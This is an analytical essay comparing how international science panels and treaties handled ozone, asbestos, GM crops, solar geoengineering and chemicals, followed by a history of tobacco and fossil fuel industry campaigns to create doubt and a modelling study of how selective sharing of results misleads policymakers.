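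Because the treaty requires consensus, the parties have never voted on listing chrysotile, but they have argued about the consensus rule. Hazards, a workplace safety magazine close to the trade unions, reported that governments friendly to the industry blocked a 2017 proposal to allow listing by a 75% vote. In 2023 supporters of reform proposed a new annex for chemicals that the parties had failed to list. The annex would bind only the countries that ratified it. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), the proposal narrowly missed the three-fourths majority it needed.

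At the 2025 conference, the parties considered ten chemicals and listed two. One was fenthion, a toxic pesticide that African farmers use against flocks of quelea birds. The rule had let a few countries block its listing for ten years because they saw no other way to protect their crops. Allan and colleagues report that an experienced observer wondered whether help with alternative methods had changed their minds.

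At the same joint meetings, governments agreed to eliminate the pesticide chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, but could not agree even to list it for information and consent under the Rotterdam Convention. The Stockholm Convention allows a vote if consensus fails, which gives objectors a reason to compromise. However, the chlorpyrifos ban also came with a long list of temporary exemptions, and some parties to the Stockholm Convention, including India, are bound by a new ban only if they ratify it. The possibility of a vote may therefore explain only part of the difference.

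Opponents of listing a chemical under the Rotterdam Convention have concerns besides protecting a harmful trade. In the Convention's draft report (2025), opponents of listing several pesticides said that listing raises farmers' costs in practice, and Brazil said that private certification schemes treat a listed chemical as forbidden. A delegate speaking for a group of countries replied that a study had found no conclusive evidence that listing affects the pesticide trade.

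### Genetically modified crops

Unlike asbestos producers, who disputed the finding that their product was dangerous, producers of genetically modified (GM) food welcomed the finding that it posed no added danger. The US National Academies reached that conclusion in 2016 about the GM foods then on the market, after reviewing about 900 studies. The public was much less convinced. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 88% of members of a large American scientific society said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults.

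About 300 researchers endorsed a statement, published in 2015, that there was no consensus on the safety of GM crops. They argued that some modified crops could be harmful even if others are safe, so each needs its own assessment. The World Health Organization also recommends assessing each GM food separately, so part of the dispute is whether anyone can make a general claim about the safety of GM crops. Researchers can compare the chemical composition of two crops and feed both to animals, but no study can exclude every long-term effect, so opponents can always ask for more research.

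Consumers saw little benefit from GM crops designed mainly to resist insects and weedkillers. They lost little by buying conventional food instead, whatever they thought of the evidence. European farmers and retailers could also profit from selling GM-free food.

No international body decides whether countries must accept GM crops. In the European Union, a scientific agency assesses each crop and the member states then vote, with larger countries counting for more. They have repeatedly failed to reach the required majority for or against approval, leaving the decision to the European Commission. The Union imports large amounts of GM animal feed. But since 2015 it has let member states ban cultivation without having to dispute the safety findings, and more than half soon did. Velasco and colleagues observe that the global debate is now often about ethics, economics and governance. A panel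 on food safety could not have settled who should own seeds or whether a country wants industrial farming.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Scientists therefore know that the method can work, but they can rely only on models to estimate how years of spraying would affect rainfall in each region. Nobody can measure in advance whether governments would use the technology as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

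In 2019 Switzerland and several other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly, which works by consensus, to commission an assessment of geoengineering, including ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the proposal, preferring to leave the subject to the IPCC, and Switzerland withdrew it.

Switzerland tried again in 2024, with Monaco, this time on solar geoengineering alone. The original text called for an expert group to write a report on possible uses, risks and ethical questions (Malay Mail, 2024). Many more governments joined the debate than before (McLaren and Corry, 2024, *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*). African countries wanted the text to recognise their environment ministers' call for a global agreement not to use the technology, while the United States wanted a very different outcome. The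 sponsors withdrew this proposal too.

Some opponents objected to the assessment itself. ETC Group's *A solar geoengineering Trojan horse at UNEA-6* (2024) warns that advocates of the technology could use an expert group to become the main authority on it. Legal Planet's *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (2024) takes the opposite view, that a resolution could have led to a global assessment that drew on many kinds of knowledge. ETC Group's concern is reasonable, because whoever selects the experts and frames the questions can make a technology look like a normal option. But scientists are already studying solar geoengineering, and the 2022 assessment for the Montreal Protocol had a chapter on spraying particles into the stratosphere. Without a global body, governments that oppose the technology have less say over which questions such studies address.

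Opponents of solar radiation modification (SRM) were not solely responsible for the failure of the UNEA-6 resolution on it. *A Controversial SRM Resolution Was Withdrawn at UNEA-6*, published by DSG, a group that promotes public deliberation on geoengineering, notes that the African countries did not oppose adopting the resolution, despite their strong opposition to the technology.

### Chemicals and waste

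The newest panel, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution, was founded by governments in June 2025 and has not yet begun arguing over findings. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) notes that most of the 350,000 chemicals in use have little or no safety data. Some harms, such as those of lead, are well documented. Those who could lose include the makers and users of almost every industrial product, and substitutes vary from one chemical to the next.

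The founders had agreed that the panel would settle matters of substance by consensus but could vote on procedure, which should have prevented a deadlock over procedure. But this provision was in draft rules that the panel still had to adopt, and at the first plenary, in Geneva in February 2026, delegates agreed on only 12 of the 50. They elected a chair and most of the other officers by borrowing one rule from the UN Environment Assembly. They did not adopt an agenda, set up a trust fund, choose a home for the secretariat or fix a date for the next session.

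Colombia proposed using the Assembly's other rules until the panel had its own, and many countries agreed. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, opposed this with support from Russia, Brazil, Argentina and others, and wanted delegates to finish the panel's rules first. Russia also had a more specific reason to object, because Eastern Europe had more candidates than officer seats and the Assembly's rules would have allowed a vote that the Russian candidate might lose.

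Delegates also disagreed about how open the panel should be. Some wanted two-thirds of the members to agree before an observer could speak, and two wanted to allow private meetings. At the founding, governments had left observers' access partly to the chair's discretion, a compromise that the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Global progress* calls imperfect. Delegates hardly discussed the expert committee that is supposed to do the scientific work. The Bulletin's reporters could not tell whether geopolitics, economic interests or a wish to restrain pollution science was most to blame.

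According to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting*, 90 members sent delegates to Bangkok in October 2026 for informal talks on the rules. By early December the plenary had not resumed. One observer at the February session thought the first assessments might appear in 2030, but considered even that date very ambitious.

### Which differences matter?

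| Case | Could anyone measure the harm? | Who stood to lose? | Were there substitutes? | How do governments decide? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Only from 1985 | A few large CFC producers | Yes for sprays, later for cooling | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote to tighten limits | Worldwide phase-out |
| Radiation | Fallout yes, harm from small doses no | States testing nuclear weapons | Underground tests | UNSCEAR assesses, other bodies regulate | Respected assessments; three powers ended atmospheric tests in 1963 |
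| Asbestos | Yes, after decades | Producing countries and companies | Yes | Consensus only | No listing of chrysotile since 2006 |
| GM crops | Studies found no added risk from approved foods | Seed companies if countries refuse the crops | Conventional crops | Each country decides; weighted votes in the EU | Broad scientific agreement on food safety, continuing political dispute |
| Solar geoengineering | Mostly through models | Unclear, and different for each country | Emission cuts, though they act more slowly | Consensus | No assessment commissioned in 2019 or 2024 |
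| Chemicals and waste | For some chemicals only | Many industries | For some chemicals | Consensus on substance, votes on procedure once the rules exist | A panel without rules |

Good measurements do not seem to be enough to make governments act. Scientists understood the harm from asbestos in 2006 much better than they understood the ozone hole in 1987, yet governments acted on ozone and stalled on asbestos. The larger difference is what the objectors had to give up. DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, whereas a country with an asbestos mine can sell only asbestos from it. Canada dropped its objection on chrysotile only after its last mines had closed, which fits the same pattern. The case of fenthion is less clear. Help with alternative methods may have won over the objectors, but Chad, Ghana and other supporters of the listing were still asking for such help in 2025.

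The decision rule seems to matter most when a few governments have a strong interest in blocking a result that most others want. It matters less when disagreement is widespread, as the EU's votes on GM crops show. A consensus rule doesn't always produce deadlock. The parties to the Rotterdam Convention, for example, have added almost 30 chemicals under such a rule to the treaty's original 27. The question experts are asked probably matters too. Chemists could establish whether CFCs destroy ozone, but expertise can't settle whether the world should allow solar geoengineering, and governments that disagree about that have a reason to fight over who assesses it.

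Six cases cannot prove any of this. They are well-known successes and failures, chosen for contrast, and a random sample of risks might look quite different. There are almost as many possible explanations as cases, and ozone had several favourable conditions at once, so we can't tell from these cases which conditions were necessary. Some conditions were also partly results of the treaty. For example, CFC substitutes became profitable because governments promised to restrict CFCs. Finally, banning a chemical, listing it for trade and founding a panel are different kinds of outcome and not equally difficult.

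The Rotterdam Convention could provide a better test. Its scientific committee has recommended many chemicals to the same parties under the same rule. Researchers could record which chemicals had substitutes and which had a producer among the parties, then compare how long each took to be listed.

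## How does organised denial work?

Companies seldom announce that they want to create doubt, so historians have reconstructed organised denial mainly from internal documents that emerged through lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries. The tobacco industry's documents are the most complete. They show how the industry kept telling the public that the link between smoking and cancer was unsettled after many of its own chemists had concluded that smoking causes cancer.

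### The tobacco campaign

By 1953 several large studies had found that people with lung cancer were far more likely than others to have smoked, and experimenters had produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar. In mid-December that year the heads of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Only Liggett stayed away, according to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*. The companies that attended hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In memos from that month, quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*, the firm wrote that the executives wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". It also called the link to cancer "a serious problem of public relations".

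Hill & Knowlton advised the companies to sponsor research as well as dispute other people's. The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which had a first-year budget of $1.2 million and support from 23 Hill & Knowlton employees (Los Angeles Times, 1994). They announced it on 4 January 1954 in *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (Tobacco Industry Research Committee, 1954), a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about which was to blame, and that there was "no proof" that cigarettes were a cause. They also promised to pay for research under a respected scientist and an advisory board with no stake in the industry.

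Some eminent scientists did doubt the link in 1954, so the advertisement had some basis. The word "proof" made it effective. Nobody can make one group of people smoke for thirty years and forbid another to, so a company that accepts only experimental proof in humans can ask for more research indefinitely.

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee did little to find out whether smoking caused cancer. Tobacco companies picked its advisory board, and none of the board's first members was known to think that smoking caused cancer. Its scientific head, Clarence Little, refused to sponsor studies of smokers' health or of the smoke itself. In 1989, only one in six of the scientists with grants said that their work had anything to do with smoking and health. Much of the funded research was sound science on other subjects, and the companies could cite it as evidence that they were still looking for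 the answer. The historian Allan Brandt argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that the strategy depended on giving academics a financial tie to the industry.

The sugar industry did this before tobacco companies, founding a research body in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that the tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director.

In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds surveyed the literature and concluded that the studies tended to confirm the link between smoking and lung cancer. A British American Tobacco scientist who toured American and Canadian laboratories in 1958 reported that all but one of the people he had met believed smoking caused the disease. Executives may have been slower to believe it. An industry lawyer recalled that in 1953 many of them expected the charge to prove false. The companies could much less plausibly claim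 ignorance after 1964, when the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, but they went on disputing that finding for more than thirty years.

The best-known sentence in the tobacco papers comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo: "Doubt is our product since it is the best means of competing" with the facts in the public's mind. Some accounts attribute it to other companies. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* says the memo proposed adding text defending smoking to cigarette advertisements. Its author also wrote that a public controversy would be a chance to put across "the real facts", so he may have believed in his product. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal*.

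In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found most of the big tobacco companies liable under a law against racketeering. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she held that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", suppressed research and destroyed documents. A 1998 settlement had already dissolved the research committee's successor and two similar bodies. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that Kessler barred the companies from rebuilding them.

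### The attack on chapter 8

Oil, coal, car and electricity companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. Around the end of 1995, its technical advisers drafted a primer on climate science. They called the basis of the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions "well established", and wrote that rival theories offered no convincing arguments against this. The coalition cut both passages before publication, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Brulle, Franta and colleagues, 2026), which was submitted to the US Supreme Court in support of local governments suing ExxonMobil and Suncor. However, the advisers also wrote in the draft that claims to have already detected a human effect on the climate were unjustified.

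Chapter 8 of the IPCC's 1995 scientific report covered the detection of human influence on climate. Its lead author was Benjamin Santer, a climate scientist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. In November 1995, governments met in Madrid to approve the report's summary and argued at length over the sentence stating the chapter's conclusion. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted it. The scientists had wanted to call the human influence "appreciable", but the meeting settled on "discernible".

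Santer then revised the chapter to answer comments from reviewers and governments, as the leaders of the IPCC's science group had asked. He also removed the summary at its end, because the other chapters had one only at the beginning. In May 1996, shortly before publication, the Global Climate Coalition circulated a paper accusing the IPCC of "scientific cleansing", a phrase that recalled ethnic cleansing in the recent Bosnian war. At a briefing in Congress that month, industry representatives accused Santer to his face of secretly altering the report.

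On 12 June *The Wall Street Journal* published an article by Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Seitz wrote that he had never witnessed "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He quoted three sentences that had disappeared from the chapter. According to one of them, no study had positively attributed any of the observed climate change to human causes.

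Santer and 40 colleagues replied that the IPCC's procedures called for such revisions, that the published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length, and that Seitz had taken no part in the assessment. The newspaper shortened their letter and left out the names of the 40. The American Meteorological Society later printed the full text in its bulletin and defended Santer.

Santer did make the deletions after governments had accepted the chapter. The US State Department had asked that the authors be ready to change their text after the Madrid meeting, which looked to suspicious readers like political orders. In *Self-Governance and Peer Review in Science-for-Policy* (2001), Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider concluded that the chapter's authors had acted properly but that the IPCC's rules were vague about changes made so late. In 1999 the IPCC added review editors, who check that authors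 deal fairly with every comment.

The charge of corruption was therefore false, but anyone could understand that a scientist had deleted sentences about doubt, while few outsiders could judge whether the pattern of warming matched the effect of greenhouse gases. Santer had to spend months defending his conduct instead of explaining his finding. Any panel whose authors revise a text after meeting officials is open to the same accusation.

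### The people and the 1998 plan

Frederick Seitz worked on both the tobacco and climate campaigns. He had overseen a programme through which R.J. Reynolds gave about $45 million to medical research, and in 1996 he chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed climate findings. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace him and three other physicists, Fred Singer, William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow, through several disputes. Singer, for example, questioned the evidence on CFCs, second-hand smoke and global warming. Oreskes and Conway attribute this mainly to conviction, as the four had worked on Cold War science and saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. Nierenberg's son and two co-authors have challenged the book's account of Nierenberg's role in a 1983 climate report.

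The campaigns against tobacco and climate science shared think tanks as well as people. In December 1997, governments agreed in Kyoto on a treaty to cut emissions. The following April, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Joe Walker, 1998) set out a response for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association. Exxon, Chevron and the electricity company Southern helped draft it, as did staff from the Marshall Institute and other groups. One of these groups was The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which Philip Morris had helped create in 1993 to contest the evidence on second-hand smoke.

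The drafters explained that they wanted to dispute the science because opponents of the treaty had so far argued mostly about its cost, which made the United States look selfish. In a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58% said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted the human role in climate change. The drafters said victory would come when "average citizens" and the media recognised the uncertainties in the science and when those who promoted the treaty on the basis of that science seemed "out of touch with reality".

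The plan proposed spending $600,000, plus the cost of advertising, to recruit and train five scientists who were new to the public debate and to supply journalists with articles and briefings. Another $300,000 would go on reaching politicians, business leaders and schools. The largest item was $5 million over at least two years for a data centre in Washington that would be "a sound scientific alternative to the IPCC". The centre would find scientists "whose research in this field supports our position" and pay for a critique of the IPCC's work. Progress would be measured by the number of sceptical news stories, talk show appearances and members of Congress reached.

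*The New York Times* disclosed the plan the same month, and industry officials said the companies had not formally approved it. The plan is therefore better evidence of what its drafters wanted than of what they did. They also wrote that most true climate scientists already agreed with them, and may have believed it. But they had chosen the conclusion before commissioning the research, and none of their measures of success depended on whether it was right.

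### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon began its own climate research in the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examines 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 usable temperature forecasts. It compares each forecast with actual warming up to 2019, using the method that Hausfather and colleagues had applied to academic and government models.

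Between 63 and 83% of Exxon's warming forecasts were accurate, meaning that they matched measurements within the statistical margin of error. The average forecast was 0.2°C of warming per decade. Academic and government models did about as well. Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to be detectable by 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC reported a "discernible" human influence on climate in 1995, at the early end of that range.

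This does not mean that Exxon had secret knowledge. Five of the twelve documents were published papers, and some of the forecasts in the memos came from outside researchers. An executive in 1982 also could not have known that the forecasts would prove accurate. The University of Notre Dame's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* includes ExxonMobil's response that its understanding "has developed along with that of the broader scientific community". Supran and colleagues' results support that claim, but they also make the company's public statements harder to defend, because Exxon had the same knowledge as other climate researchers.

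In 1982 the head of one of Exxon's laboratories told a colleague that there was "a clear scientific consensus" about the effects of more carbon dioxide on the climate. A 1988 memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in public, and in 1996 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, called the evidence of a human effect on the climate "inconclusive". There was real uncertainty in 1988, and two years later the IPCC still thought unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for at least a decade. Exxon's advertisements emphasising uncertainty became harder to excuse with each later year. Two of the three researchers who wrote the 2023 study of Exxon's climate forecasts disclose that they have given expert help to plaintiffs in climate lawsuits, but anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record.

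### How much money was involved?

The most quoted figure on the funding of organised climate denial, about $900 million a year, comes from the sociologist Robert Brulle's *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014). The paper identified 118 American organisations that opposed action on climate change and added up the income of the 91 with available tax records between 2003 and 2010. Several news reports described the total as the amount these groups spent fighting climate policy, which Brulle had not claimed. Many of the groups were general conservative think tanks that also worked on taxes, schools and defence, and their tax returns do not show how much they spent on climate. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the groups' climate spending and may be far above the true amount.

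Brulle also traced $558 million in grants from 140 foundations to the same groups over the eight years, or about $70 million a year. These grants, too, paid for the groups' work on all subjects. A growing share came through Donors Trust, a fund that lets donors stay anonymous, while traceable gifts from ExxonMobil fell.

Exxon itself paid at least $37 million between 1998 and 2019 to groups that disputed climate science or opposed climate policy, according to Brulle and colleagues' brief. That averages less than $2 million a year. These figures don't measure influence, since a small grant to a willing group may achieve more than a large advertising budget. Nobody has a complete record of what companies spent through trade associations and public relations firms.

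### What the tactics act on

| Target | Tobacco | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Grants for work on other causes of disease | Grants for work that blamed the Sun for warming |
| The panel | Delaying a government risk assessment | The charges over chapter 8; the planned rival to the IPCC |
| Scientists | Advertisements against the author of a study on smokers' wives | Accusations against Santer; lawsuits against others |
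| The media | The "Frank Statement" | Newspaper advertisements; training for sceptical scientists |
| The law | A secret front group against regulation | Forged letters to Congress |

Organised denial works partly by funding research that supports alternative explanations. Wei-Hock Soon, an astrophysicist who attributed recent warming to the Sun, received more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests between 2001 and 2012, Brulle and colleagues report. He did not disclose this funding in at least eleven papers. Soon has said that money never motivated his research. Failing to disclose funding deprives readers of a reason to check a result more carefully, though it does not make the result wrong. A Mobil climate expert had privately found the solar theory unpersuasive in the 1990s.

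An industry can attack a panel from outside or influence it from within. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe a "sand in the gears" strategy, in which Philip Morris used political and administrative obstacles to delay a US government assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years. The company was more polite to an Institute of Medicine committee advising the government on supposedly less harmful tobacco products. It argued that the committee should hear all stakeholders, and pointed out that Canada had put industry scientists on similar bodies. The committee invited the tobacco companies, which presented messages prepared with lawyers and consultants. The companies were satisfied with the committee's report, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*. The argument for hearing all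 stakeholders was effective because a panel does need to treat affected parties fairly for them to consider it legitimate.

Philip Morris also prepared for a European study of second-hand smoke by the World Health Organization's cancer agency. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz reported in *The Lancet* in 2000 that the study cost about $2 million over ten years and the company planned to spend as much on its response in a single year.

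Attacks on individual scientists take up their time and serve as a warning to their colleagues. In 1981 the Tobacco Institute ran advertisements claiming that there was a statistical error in a study by Takeshi Hirayama, who had found more lung cancer among the wives of Japanese smokers. Industry consultants privately thought that Hirayama was right. Kuh (2026) notes in *Law and Climate Disinformation* that so many climate scientists have faced costly lawsuits that a charity now exists to defend them.

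Front groups make a company's interest look like public opinion. R.J. Reynolds created Get Government Off Our Back in 1994 to fight federal tobacco regulation. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) found that the group attracted public and political support while the company kept its role secret. *The Climate Deception Dossiers* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) includes a cruder case. In 2009, a lobbying firm working for a coal industry group sent members of Congress forged letters in the names of local charities, and the coal group blamed the firm.

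In March 2026, researchers from Stanford, the University of Sydney and the University of California, San Francisco, published a study of an archive of internal company papers in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that chemical and fossil fuel companies had copied the tobacco industry's methods to hide the harms of their products and avoid regulation, according to Wittenberg (2026), in *Paper tells how industries 'shape the narrative' on health threats*. The researchers also argued that industry influence had kept a presidential commission on chronic disease from pressing for limits on pesticides such as glyphosate.

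The archive began with papers from tobacco lawsuits and consists mainly of documents obtained through courts and information requests. It can show that the methods recur, but not how common they are among companies that nobody has sued. The researchers belong to the Center to End Corporate Harm, so they are not neutral either. Another reason the known cases nearly all involve industry, according to the European Environment Agency, is that sponsoring, publishing and criticising research on this scale is expensive. Public health groups also have an interest in the outcome, but seldom have the money to do this.

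### From denial to delay

As the evidence of warming grew, oil companies stopped disputing it. In 1997, Suncor's chief executive said that "we can't ignore the scientific consensus", and the company announced a $2.2 billion expansion of its oil sands. By 2007, ExxonMobil had accepted that climate change posed serious risks and promised to stop funding groups that denied it. Brulle and colleagues report that ExxonMobil still gave more than $14 million between 2008 and 2019 to groups that disputed the science or opposed policies the company said it supported.

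In *Computer-Assisted Classification of Contrarian Claims about Climate Change* (2021), Travis Coan and colleagues measured part of the change by training a program to sort the claims in about 250,000 documents from conservative think tanks and sceptical blogs. The think tanks increasingly attacked climate policies, while the blogs still concentrated on the science and the scientists. William Lamb and colleagues, in *Discourses of Climate Delay* (2020), sorted the newer arguments into four kinds: that others should act first, that minor changes or future technology will be enough, that action would cost too much, and that it is already too late.

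Companies argued about both science and cost from the start and later relied on the argument that still worked, so the change was less tidy than "from denial to delay" suggests. Geoffrey Supran, who led the study of Exxon's projections, told the Senate Budget Committee about a 1989 Exxon memo that advised more emphasis on "costs/political realities". In 1998, the American Petroleum Institute's drafters complained that industry had argued too much about cost and too little about science.

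Many arguments for delay are legitimate. A carbon tax can be badly designed, and a country can reasonably ask what its neighbours will do. Such claims count as organised denial only if they misstate the harm itself. Other arguments for delay can mislead without misstating the harm. ExxonMobil, for example, advertised that it would have the technical ability to make 10,000 barrels of fuel a day from algae by 2025. One of its scientists testified in 2025 that this was "completely impossible to achieve". The company reportedly spent $350 million on the algae programme and nearly $175 million on advertising it.

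### How the companies and think tanks defend themselves

At their trial, the tobacco companies argued that they had made the promises in the 1954 "Frank Statement" sincerely and had kept them in the following decades. Judge Kessler rejected this argument after nine months of evidence. Tobacco is the only campaign discussed here on which a court has ruled in full.

ExxonMobil says its critics quote it selectively. It objected that a 2017 study by Supran and Oreskes compared Exxon's research with advertisements by Mobil, a separate company until 1999. The complaint was fair, but the two researchers then examined 1,448 advertisements and reached the same conclusion about each company. In 2019 ExxonMobil won a case in which New York State accused it of misleading investors about how it calculated the future cost of climate rules. The judge noted that the case concerned securities fraud, not climate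 change.

Think tanks such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute reject the charge that money bought their views, saying that donors support them for opinions they already hold. Oreskes and Conway's account of Seitz and his colleagues suggests that this is often true. But it does not rebut the separate charge that companies paid to make a small group of sceptics look like half of a divided profession. Kuh thinks it is clear that some fossil fuel companies lied, though she accepts that their individual roles and motives are open to debate. She also considers it unsettled whether the US Constitution protects such statements as free speech.

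In the case Brulle and colleagues' brief addresses, the companies have so far relied on a different argument. Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 for deceiving the public about the dangers of fossil fuels, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 5 October 2026. The companies' lawyer warned that a ruling for Boulder would let some 90,000 local governments make energy policy through juries, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). The justices considered whether federal law bars the suit, CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reported. The justices did not examine whether the companies had deceived anyone, and no jury had heard the evidence in eight years of litigation.

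## How much does organised denial change what people believe?

Internal documents show what companies wanted the public to believe, but not how far they succeeded. Americans might have been slow to turn against cigarettes anyway. As Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) point out in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, smoking was part of everyday life, even for doctors and legislators, and tobacco companies made large political donations. Because nobody can rerun the 1950s without the industry's campaign, the three philosophers built a computer model in which they could add or remove a propagandist and leave everything else the same.

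### A model of selective sharing

In the model, scientists compare two actions, such as an old treatment and a new one. They know that the old treatment works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random degree of belief that it is better. In every round, only those who favour the new treatment test it, each a fixed number of times. They share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and the scientists then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief.

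Policymakers don't run tests. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse. The propagandist doesn't invent results or influence the scientists.

Suppose that a new treatment works for 60% of patients, that the only rival hypothesis is that it works for 40%, and that each study treats ten patients. On average six patients will recover, but by chance about 17% of honest studies will have fewer than five recoveries. About three in every twenty studies will therefore wrongly favour the 40% hypothesis.

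To apply Bayes' rule, a policymaker multiplies her odds on the 60% hypothesis by how much more probable each result is under that hypothesis than under its rival. For a study with *s* recoveries out of ten, the multiplier is 1.5 to the power of (2*s* − 10). Six recoveries multiply the odds by 2.25, four divide them by 2.25, and five leave them unchanged.

| What the policymaker has seen | Odds that the treatment works for 60% | Her belief |
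|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two studies with six recoveries each | 5.06 to 1 | 84% |
| The same two, plus three selected studies with four recoveries each | 0.44 to 1 | 31% |
| All 20 studies, with 120 recoveries among 200 patients | About 11 million to 1 | Almost 100% |

Every study she saw was genuine and her arithmetic was correct, but she mistakenly treated three selected studies as a random sample. If she had known that the propagandist had searched 20 studies for bad results, she should have drawn the opposite conclusion. A treatment that worked for only 40% of patients would have produced about 13 studies with fewer than five recoveries, so finding just three is strong evidence that the real treatment works better than that.

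Weatherall and colleagues describe the contest as a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist. In this example, the bad results the propagandist can find among 20 studies outweigh, on average, four typical honest studies but not five. A policymaker who reads at least five of the 20 will therefore tend to move slowly towards the truth. Doubling the number of scientists does not help her if she still reads only five studies, because the propagandist then has about six bad results to pass on. When the propagandist is winning, a long scientific debate makes matters worse, because each round produces more bad results to pass on.

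### Why small studies help the propagandist

If each study has 100 patients instead of ten, fewer than 2% of studies point the wrong way. Researchers who divide 200 patients among 20 studies of ten have a 97% chance of producing at least one result that a propagandist can use. If they run two studies of 100 instead, the chance is about 3%.

Study size matters in the same way when the propagandist pays for the research. With 1,000 patients, a company could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the failures, about 400 in this example. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour the new treatment. But Weatherall and colleagues found that sharing other people's results often works better than producing new ones, especially when many scientists are running small studies. Sharing is also cheaper and harder to detect. A company can even pay for sound research on a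 different subject. The tobacco industry supported the work of Wilhelm Hueper, who convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer, because evidence of another cause drew attention away from cigarettes.

The danger from selectively presented results is greatest in fields where effects are modest and data are expensive, as in much of medicine and psychology. Universities add to it when they reward researchers for publishing many papers, because this favours several small studies over one large one. Anyone who pools all the results can detect the selection, and an assessment panel that reviews the whole literature does roughly this. A minister who knows the literature only from a few briefings can still be misled.

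The model leaves out much that matters in practice. Its policymakers never learn to distrust the propagandist, although many people would discount a study from a cigarette company. They have no party loyalties, voters or donors, and nobody campaigns on the other side. The policymakers may also count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar. They consider the model, together with the historical record, a strong reason to believe that the tobacco strategy contributed to the long delay in regulation. The model supports the more modest conclusion that honest data and honest reasoning would not have been enough to prevent such a delay.

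### Balanced reporting

Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. In another version of the model, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who shares one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, because the results supporting it were on average slightly stronger, but often much more slowly than when the reporter chose two results at random. Balanced reporting never made their beliefs more accurate than random selection did.

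The main evidence that newspapers did this with climate change is Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004). They searched four leading American newspapers for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002, found 3,543 and read a sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether people were causing the warming. About 53% of the 340 gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to natural variation alone, and 35% mentioned both but emphasised the human role. Another 6% presented only the human role, and the remaining 6% stressed doubts about it.

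In 1988 and 1989, most stories emphasised the human role in climate change. Coverage shifted to balance in 1990, which Boykoff and Boykoff attribute to the politicisation of the subject and to a small group of sceptics whom journalists began to quote. The timing is consistent with an effect of organised denial, since the Global Climate Coalition was founded in 1989. But in 1990 the IPCC had not yet detected a human influence. A balanced story in 1991 was therefore much closer to the science than one in 2002, a year after the IPCC had said that warming was "likely" to be mainly human-caused. Boykoff and Boykoff nevertheless compared coverage from all 15 years with what they took to be a consistent consensus.

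They also found that 78% of 367 stories gave balanced accounts of what to do about warming, and they considered this a distortion too, because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory action. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected that the paper confused what science says with what people ought to do. The objection is sound, because whether emission cuts should be compulsory is a political question, and a newspaper has good reason to report more than one answer.

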